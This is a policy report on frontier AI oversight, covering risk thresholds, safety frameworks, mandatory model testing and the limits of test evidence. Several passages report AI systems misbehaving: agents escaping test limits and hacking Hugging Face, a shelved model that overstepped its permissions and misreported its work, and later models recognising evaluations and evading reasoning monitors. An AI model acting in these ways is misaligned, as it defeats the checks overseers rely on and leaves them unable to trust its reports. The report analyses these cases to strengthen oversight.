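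This method still depends on rough estimates, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company has an incentive to produce low ones. But a stated limit lets outsiders see when a company has loosened its standards. Without one, companies tend to compare their models with earlier or rival models, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6, even though no single increase looks alarming.

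There is less controversy about who should set the limit than about what it should be. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. But *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), points out that experts disagree about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are. Any number a government chose now would be a political judgement informed by evidence, as HSE's numbers partly were.

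### The other criteria

**Coverage** means that the rules apply to every developer, model and danger that could cause the harm in question. A law can miss a developer if the compute threshold is too high, or miss a danger if the law doesn't list it. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had committed to a process for finding new kinds of danger. Coverage also depends on a law's purpose. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned about software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for disciplinary action, and no law on frontier AI would deal with either.

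**Access to information** means the overseer can see enough to reach its own conclusion. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outside testers may need the training data, records of how people use the model, and even its internal workings to interpret its behaviour reliably. Thieves would want all of these too, so wider access requires better security. The UK's AISI has no legal right to any of this information.

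**Independence** means that the people doing the checking don't gain from a favourable result. Ziosi and colleagues describe early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Public officials can have conflicts of interest too. In a letter to the AI minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. ARIA doesn't regulate Anthropic, but it funds a lot of AI research.

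**Power to act** means that the overseer can require changes to a model, restrict it or stop it. Britain's communications and data protection regulators can't approve or refuse new AI products in advance, according to Computer Weekly. Yet regulators told a parliamentary committee that a lack of resources holds them back, not a lack of legal powers. These statements are compatible, because the regulators have powers over AI once it is in use but lack the staff to use them fully, while nobody in the UK has the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

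**Speed** means acting before the harm becomes irreversible. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the September letter, Onwurah was still asking the minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. The speed required depends on the harm. A regulator can take months over a biased hiring tool and then order compensation, but an overseer must decide about an open-weight model before it is published.

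**Skilled staff** who are also independent are hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of the US national laboratories. It would also restrict staff from moving between the examiners and the companies they examine. This restriction protects independence but makes the job less attractive to anyone who might later want to work for a developer.

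**Proportionate cost** means that a mechanism prevents more harm than it causes through expense and delay. Uncertainty about the rules adds to that harm. In a UK parliamentary debate in January 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed rules while the government left them "in a state of flux". That complaint is an argument for settling the rules soon, whether they are strict or light.

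**Limits on the overseer's power** protect developers and the public from arbitrary decisions. ARI says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases without specifying its criteria. An official with that freedom can act quickly, but companies can't know how to comply, and the official could favour an ally or punish a critic. Suitable limits include written criteria, a duty to give reasons, a right of appeal and a time limit. For example, ARI's proposed emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

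### What the UK committee and ARI ask for

Two lists published in 2026 can help check these criteria. The Commons committee names ten gaps in British oversight of AI, and ARI sets six minimum conditions for a US federal law.

| Subject | UK committee's ten gaps | ARI's six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk and standards | I. No definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | 1. Developers alone do not set standards; 2. Standards are mandatory, enforceable and set by government |
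| Testing before release | II. No statutory powers for model access; V. No safety evidence before release | 3. Models must pass substantive, transparent evaluation |
| Outside checks | III. No independent verification of safety claims | 5. Independent assurance that developers meet standards |
| Power to stop a model | VII. No powers to restrict or halt deployment | 4. A rules-based way to restrict or pause deployment |
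| Use inside the company | IV. Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | – |
| Incidents | VI. No mandatory reporting | – |
| Open-weight models | VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | – |
| Liability | IX. Inadequate liability and redress | 6 (in part). Compliance gives no immunity from lawsuits |
| Whistleblowers | X. Insufficient protection | – |
| State law | – | 6. Narrow preemption, and only by a strong federal law |

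The lists share three core requirements. The government decides what is safe enough, someone independent checks the developer's claims, and the authorities stop a model in serious cases. ARI's later blueprint also covers internal deployment, incident reports and whistleblowers, so the two differ less on those subjects than they appear to in the table.

The remaining differences mostly reflect where the authors are. Most leading developers are in the US or China, so British officials can't count on seeing a model before its release. The committee also expects cheap open-weight models from China to spread through the British economy, which explains its concern with releases that nobody can reverse. In the US, three states have already passed frontier AI laws, and ARI wants to stop Congress from replacing them with something weaker.

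Neither list limits the burden of regulation. Critics of regulation would want a limit, and the evidence on drug approval gives them good reason. They could ask for a cap on fees, a deadline after which a model may go ahead if the regulator hasn't answered, and a published estimate of each rule's costs and the harm it prevents. The estimate is the weakest of these ideas for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works badly where uncertainty is high and much of the harm is hard to quantify, so a regulator that had to prove the value of every rule in advance might never make one. Fees and delays are easier to limit because they are easy to measure.

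Critics would also want rules to expire unless legislators renew them. ARI accepts the principle, and its whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress reauthorised it. That is a long time in AI, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. A shorter period would remove outdated rules sooner, but it would give developers a reason to put off expensive changes and lobby against renewal. A deadlocked Congress might also let a useful rule lapse. Setting separate expiry dates for the most technical requirements, such as compute thresholds, would avoid putting the whole system at risk.

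### What happens when one step is weak

An oversight mechanism that fails one of the criteria is inadequate, even if it is strong on the others. Oversight stops a dangerous model only if the rules cover the model, a test detects the danger, someone reports the result to an authority, and the authority acts in time. If each step works 90% of the time, all four work together only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, and about a third of dangerous models get through.

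| Covered | Detected | Reported | Acted on | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 90% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 36% |

If detection falls to 20%, the chain works only 15% of the time. Perfecting the other three steps would raise that to 20%, while improving detection to 50% would raise it to 36%. A government with a limited budget should therefore find the weakest step and spend its money there. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

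The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, four steps that each work 90% of the time could stop anywhere from 60% to 90% of dangerous models. They stop 60% if each step fails on different models, because the four 10% failure rates then add up to 40%, and 90% if they all fail on the same models. If one of the four steps works only 20% of the time, the range is zero to 20%, so a very weak step keeps the total low however the failures overlap.

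In practice, failures probably cluster. If half of all dangerous models came from careful developers, for whom each step works 99% of the time, and half from careless ones, for whom it works 81% of the time, each step would still work 90% of the time on average. The whole chain would stop 70% of dangerous models, slightly more than before, but it would stop 96% of those from careful developers and only 43% of those from careless ones. A model that can hide its abilities during tests is worse, because it may defeat every check that relies on its test results. A second auditor running the same tests would then add very little, while a whistleblower or a customer's report might still reveal the danger.

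The chain also leaves out safe models that the system stops by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and the system wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. If each step works 90% of the time, the system would stop between six and seven dangerous models and 99 safe ones, or about 15 safe models for each dangerous one. Developers of those safe models need a quick way to show that the regulator is wrong.

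## Safety standards and who sets them

A safety standard is a rule for what a developer must do about a danger and how others can check that the developer has done it. A complete standard has four parts: a hazard, a measurable threshold at which the hazard becomes serious, a safeguard for the developer to apply at that point, and proof that the safeguard works. For a steam boiler, the hazard is an explosion and the threshold is the boiler's maximum permitted pressure. The safeguards are a strong shell and a valve that releases steam above that pressure. For proof, an inspector fills the shell with water at one and a half times the limit and looks for leaks.

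AI's hazards are easier to identify than to measure. There is no gauge of how close a model is to being able to plan a cyberattack, and proving that a model is safe is harder still. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those nuclear operators write. But OpenAI treats this as a distant goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

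Developers currently write most of the safety standards for frontier models. This matters because a company that sets its own threshold can choose one that will never require it to do anything expensive.

### Frameworks that developers write

California's SB 53 fixes only one of the four parts, the hazard, which it defines as catastrophic risk. Each large developer chooses its own thresholds, safeguards and proof, and must describe them in its framework. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The developer need not adopt any of them, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted before the bill passed.

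The law makes it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly. The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It can make the change even if no one finds the justification convincing.

*Trust but Verify* supports letting developers design their own practices while government bodies check their claims, because developers have much of the relevant expertise. There is also a political argument for this arrangement, since CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

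### One threshold, from test result to safeguard

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for the hazards it covers, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

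OpenAI classifies a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model then still in development. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had met the threshold.

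OpenAI had started adding safeguards before it was sure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, describes tighter security for research environments and more monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring requires about 20% more computation. For the public release, OpenAI limited access to the most powerful cyber tools and added checks that can pause or stop a task. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after its first warning.

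The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company acted on a suspicion and accepted higher costs and some annoyed customers. But the framework didn't specify in advance which safeguards a Critical model would need, a gap that the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much protection was enough when a valuable product was almost ready to sell, which is when a company has the most reason to settle for less. Outsiders can see that it added safeguards, but they have no earlier promise to compare them with.

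### How developers have changed their commitments

Before April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The new version allows the release of a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old version rated a model's risk after safeguards and the new one rates its capabilities before them. In a bigger change, OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

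In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had updated the framework to focus on the risks that matter most and to set stronger requirements for reducing them. It also promised that before relaxing its requirements because of a rival, it would confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

The same update removed persuasion from the hazards the framework covers. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so their frameworks differ here because of a judgement about priorities rather than the science.

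Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it could not make its next models safe enough. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

That argument is reasonable for a single company. But if every developer reserves the right to match its rivals, the least careful one ends up setting the standard for them all. SB 53 ensures that the public hears each time a developer lowers its standards, but it cannot prevent this. Preventing it would require a rule that binds all the competitors at once.

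### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also be stricter than its published framework. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

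Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

This is the best evidence so far that a company will hold itself to a standard when that costs it money. It is weaker evidence for relying on published frameworks. The thresholds in the 2025 framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not honesty, so OpenAI could apparently have released GPT-6.1 Astra without crossing any of them. The public learned what standard OpenAI was applying only after a model had failed to meet it.

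The bar was also partly a comparison with the previous model, which may not have been honest enough itself. A company that was short of money or had a rival about to launch might have decided differently without breaking any promise.

### The EU's code of practice

European law takes some of these choices away from developers. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code, published by the European Commission in July 2025, fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code, but those that refuse still have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed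 only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, each developer still writes its own framework but has less freedom over what goes in. The framework must cover four hazards: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer must define tiers of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and hold back any model whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable tier. It must also send the framework to the EU's AI Office and record how and why each version differs from the last. OpenAI signed the code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, so it now has to assess manipulation for models it offers in Europe.

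A developer could still define "acceptable" so that its current models qualify. The AI Office can challenge such a definition, but it has been able to fine companies under these rules only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how firmly it will use that power.

### Technical standards and the European delay

Standards bodies write rules for everything from plugs to aircraft parts, mostly through committees of volunteers from companies, universities and governments. Their best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. To earn a certificate, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, choose controls from a list and justify any it leaves out, and audit itself. An outside certifier then checks that it has done so.

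ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a model's capabilities. Makers of spam filters and makers of frontier models can hold the same certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that a company is well organised, but it gives a buyer almost no information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, to be accurate, use suitable data and allow human oversight. The European Commission is relying on European standards to spell out how. Once the Commission has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026.

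Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that companies should not have to comply before they could find out what the duties required. The delay is fair to companies, but job applicants wrongly rejected by hiring tools must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

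The experts who wrote the code of practice also missed their legal deadline, by about ten weeks, but they finished in under ten months. They had a narrower subject and didn't need national standards institutes to agree on the text. Consensus gives a standard wide support, but it is a slow way to regulate a technology that changes every few months. It also favours companies that can pay staff to sit on committees for years.

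### A government floor that can only rise

ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for the contents of every large developer's framework. The law would name five hazards: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. The regulator could add to this list but not shorten it. For each hazard, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are good enough, which results trigger a response, and when it will notify the government.

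The framework would also have to state when the developer will stop work on a model. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved the disagreement. Under SB 53, by contrast, development continues regardless of what officials think of the framework.

ARI's regulator would update the minimum on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' own commitments, government analysis, independent research and its examiners' findings. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers. But it could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. A developer could not weaken a safeguard below the minimum just because a rival had done so.

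The four approaches divide up the parts of a standard as follows:

| Part | SB 53 | EU code | ISO/IEC 42001 | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Statute | Code names four; developer looks for others | Company | Statute names five; regulator may add more |
| Threshold | Developer | Developer, using tiers set in advance | Company | Developer, above a federal minimum |
| Safeguard | Developer | Developer, within the code's requirements | Company, using a list of controls | Developer, above a federal minimum |
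| Who checks the proof | Mostly the developer | AI Office, with some outside evaluation | Certifier, who checks the process | Government examiners |

A safety floor that can only rise may also preserve bad requirements. ARI says technical rules could be relaxed as the science improves, as long as the public's margin of safety does not shrink. But nobody can measure that margin for a rare catastrophe, so officials who wanted to scrap a useless test would struggle to show that scrapping it was safe, and most would probably keep it.

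The floor would also affect what developers reveal. A company that publishes a better safeguard may have to use it permanently, which is a reason not to publish. But a company that already uses a safeguard its rivals don't would gain from a rule that made them pay for it too.

### California's move towards mandatory standards

California has begun to move from requiring companies to publish their own standards to setting the standards itself. After the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on changes to the law. One option was to have independent verification organisations, which are state-approved private bodies, check companies' frameworks against standards that those organisations considered adequate. Another was a "kill switch" for frontier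 models. Kuang noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that the order revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, summarises the agency's recommendations, which went further than the order on who sets the standards. The agency proposed that the state set baseline standards and that independent bodies test whether companies meet them at every stage from training to deployment. Private verifiers would check compliance and the government would judge whether the standards are adequate, which is close to ARI's division of labour.

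The recommendations would apply the baseline to all AI companies, whereas SB 53 requires a framework only from the largest. A baseline that suited OpenAI would be too burdensome for a start-up with ten employees, so legislators would need to either keep the baseline very light or set different requirements for different companies.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills that legislators introduced in December 2026. One of them, AB 1, would require developers to assess and deal with severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, and the state would assign evaluators to the largest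 developers.

The other bill, SB 27, would require developers to devote a minimum share of their research computing to reducing risk and to publish monthly figures for independent verifiers to check. An auditor could verify that share far more easily than a claim that a model is safe. But a company could meet the quota with research that achieved nothing, so the rule would work best alongside tests of the models.

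Neither bill is law, and Newsweek notes that the draft federal preemption statute could conflict with some of California's proposals. California has already enacted a verification system, but it is not yet in place, and the state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving verifiers.

### Whether the science is too young for fixed standards

Critics of mandatory standards say that researchers know too little about AI safety to settle the rules now. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, was among OpenAI's main safeguards for Astra in August 2026. Yet the technical document OpenAI released with the model reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor its reasoning, according to InfoQ. If a law had made such monitoring the required safeguard in 2025, developers could comply today while getting much less protection from it, and they would have less reason to look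 for something better.

Developers' own safety frameworks rely on the same young science that government standards would, so waiting for that science to mature does not avoid the problem. OpenAI had to choose safeguards for Astra within weeks, whether or not anyone knew which ones would work. A government can decide whether the resulting standard applies to every developer and who may change it.

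Supporters of regulation reply that governments can set standards now and revise them regularly. Even OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "consensus safeguards today" and stronger rules as capabilities grow. Boiler regulation is a precedent. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state set up a board to write boiler rules. Other states wrote their own, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code, which it now revises every two years. Engineers in 1907 did not yet understand some of the ways boiler steel cracks, but their rules could still require inspections and safety valves.

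A two-year cycle would be too slow for AI. If a typical safeguard stays effective for six months after the regulator adopts it, a rule updated every two years would be out of date three-quarters of the time, and one updated yearly would still be out of date half the time. Six months is a guess, but Astra went from a first warning to public release in less than a month.

A better answer is to keep some parts of a standard fixed for longer than others. Hazards change slowly. Governments worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons in 2023, and they still do. A legislature can safely write these hazards into a statute, along with a duty to prove that safeguards work. Tests and safeguards change much faster, so they belong in guidance that a regulator can replace in weeks. This gives officials more discretion, which critics of regulation also dislike. It also works only if the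 regulator employs people who can tell when a method has stopped working.

Frequent revision would also be awkward for a developer partway through an expensive training run. Builders face a similar problem, and local authorities often let them finish under the code in force when they applied for a permit. Applying that rule to AI would give developers certainty, but it would exempt each new model from revisions based on what the regulator had learned since training began. As a compromise, the regulator could let the developer finish training under the old standard but require the model to meet the new one before release.

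## Mandatory evaluation of models

Developers evaluate their own models, and government bodies in the UK and the US run further tests on models that developers choose to share. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but lets them choose most of the methods. A stronger mandate would give a government, or a tester it approved, the legal right to examine a model without the developer's consent.

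### From access to decision

Testers need access to the model, and the depth of that access limits what they can learn. Testers using the customer interface can see how the finished product behaves, but they can learn little from a refusal about what information the model contains. Deeper access might include a version trained without refusals, the model's written reasoning, permission to retrain the model, or the weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected independent testers to need special access to the model and perhaps its weights.

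The testers then choose a danger and turn it into tasks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The government chose the subject, and experts assembled 600 questions about work that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well from memory. It then tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly.

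A model may score low only because the testers didn't try hard enough. To draw out its full ability, testers rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools and more time to reason, and sometimes retrain it on similar tasks. They also let it try many times, because an attacker who can tell which attempt worked needs only one success. If a model solves a hacking task on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts.

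Someone also has to decide what score is too high, because 67% on DualChem has no fixed meaning. A more direct method is to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the user could do alone. Testers give the same task to two groups of novices and let only one group use the model. If 25% succeed with the model and 10% succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. But these trials need many volunteers and can take weeks, so testers often rely on written questions.

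Tests can also be too easy. AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). When a model beats the hardest test, testers can't tell how much more it could do.

The last step is a decision, and no law in the UK or the US specifies which decision should follow from which result. In 2024 Belfield proposed a gradual change in which companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would later run the tests, and regulators might eventually decide whether to allow a release. If the results didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

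### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

| Test | Question | Example | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do with as much help as possible? | Break into a practice computer network | It succeeds |
| Behaviour | What does the model tend to do when it has a choice? | Finish an office task that a forbidden shortcut would make easier | It takes the shortcut, or hides that it did |
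| Safeguards | Can a user get around the protections? | Persuade the public version to explain how to make a nerve agent | It explains |

For a capability test, the developer should switch off the model's refusals, since a skilled user or someone who steals the model might remove them. A safeguard test should use the exact version that customers will get. Even good safeguards don't remove a model's capabilities, so a company that reports only how often its model refuses leaves out how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed.

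DualChem measured both capability and safeguards. The models often recognised that a question had dangerous uses and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, told FedScoop that researchers would expect models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such relationship.

Safeguard tests have their own errors. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite research in which models responded to harmful requests with dishonest answers that looked dangerous but were useless. Every monitor that judged only the model's output misclassified these answers as harmful, so a tester using those monitors would have counted harmless answers as safeguard failures. The same paper cites evidence that differences between models' scores often come from how researchers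 measured success rather than from how well the attacks worked.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour tests. These may be the hardest evaluations to get right, because a model's choices depend on how it interprets its situation.

### What AISI and CAISI can do

The UK's AISI, founded in 2023, is the better resourced of the two main government testers. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) puts its funding at £80 million a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. AISI has also recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the US, use its free testing software, Inspect.

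AISI is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if it judges a model less safe than the company does.

AISI lost some of its early access in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models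 From British Testers* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the US government later dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI got its access back after 17 days. By then the public had been using the new models for more than two weeks, so AISI had missed the chance to warn anyone before release.

Even without such interruptions, testers have little time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be critically dangerous. A computer can mark hundreds of written answers in that time, but testers could barely recruit the volunteers for an uplift trial. If they find a problem, they also need time to check that the developer's fix works.

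CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If it tested 30 models a year, as many as Scale tested with DualChem, it would have about $330,000 per model, which would have to cover salaries and computing.

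Congress may give the center more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

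Besides its money problems, CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reports, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both may be right, but if nobody publishes the findings, outsiders can't tell whether political pressure has changed them.

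The White House finalised a voluntary AI testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Why testing at release misses internal use

A developer's staff may use a model for months before its public release. A test required only before release would come too late to prevent any harm the model did in that time, and would never apply to a model that was not released. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its launch, so a release test would not have covered the model even if OpenAI's staff had gone on using it.

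Internal use and public release need different tests. Before release, the main worry is often that customers will misuse the model. Inside the company, the users are mostly trusted staff, but the model may have access to the company's code, security systems and the training of the next model. Before anyone connects the model to those systems, testers should check whether it exceeds its permissions, tampers with monitoring or tries to copy its weights.

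Belfield suggests starting even earlier, with a risk assessment before a large training run. The company would describe its security arrangements, its plans for testing and the abilities it expected the model to have. Nobody could test the model at that stage, but a regulator would know from the assessment when to pay attention.

Testing during training is harder to organise because a training run produces many intermediate versions. A rule could require a test after 10% of the planned computation, another each time the total doubled (at 20%, 40% and 80%), and one at the end. Developers would object to giving outside testers access so often, since a leak could reveal commercial secrets or help someone steal the weights. A less burdensome rule would have the developer run quick automatic tests and call in outsiders only when the scores jumped, but it would depend on the developer's own tests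 to detect the danger.

Tests need containment of their own, because models have broken into real companies' systems while under test.

### What a clean result is worth

If testers try 1,000 times to make a model do something harmful and it never does, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

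If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day.

| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But to show that its model fails less than once a day, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. It could run that many short conversations by computer, but not that many laboratory experiments.

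The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand slight variations on one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%.

The trials must also resemble real use. If all 1,000 were requests for help with a weapon, the 0.3% applies only to such requests. If one use in 10,000 is a request of that kind, a model with a million uses a day gets 100 such requests and would fail about once every three days. But attackers keep trying, and someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

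Finally, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This has become the most doubtful assumption for frontier models.

### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document it published with the model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Other developers' models also recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

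A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 100 of the 1,000 trials then show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The highest plausible failure rate in real use rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Making trials harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work, helps more than running more trials of the same kind.

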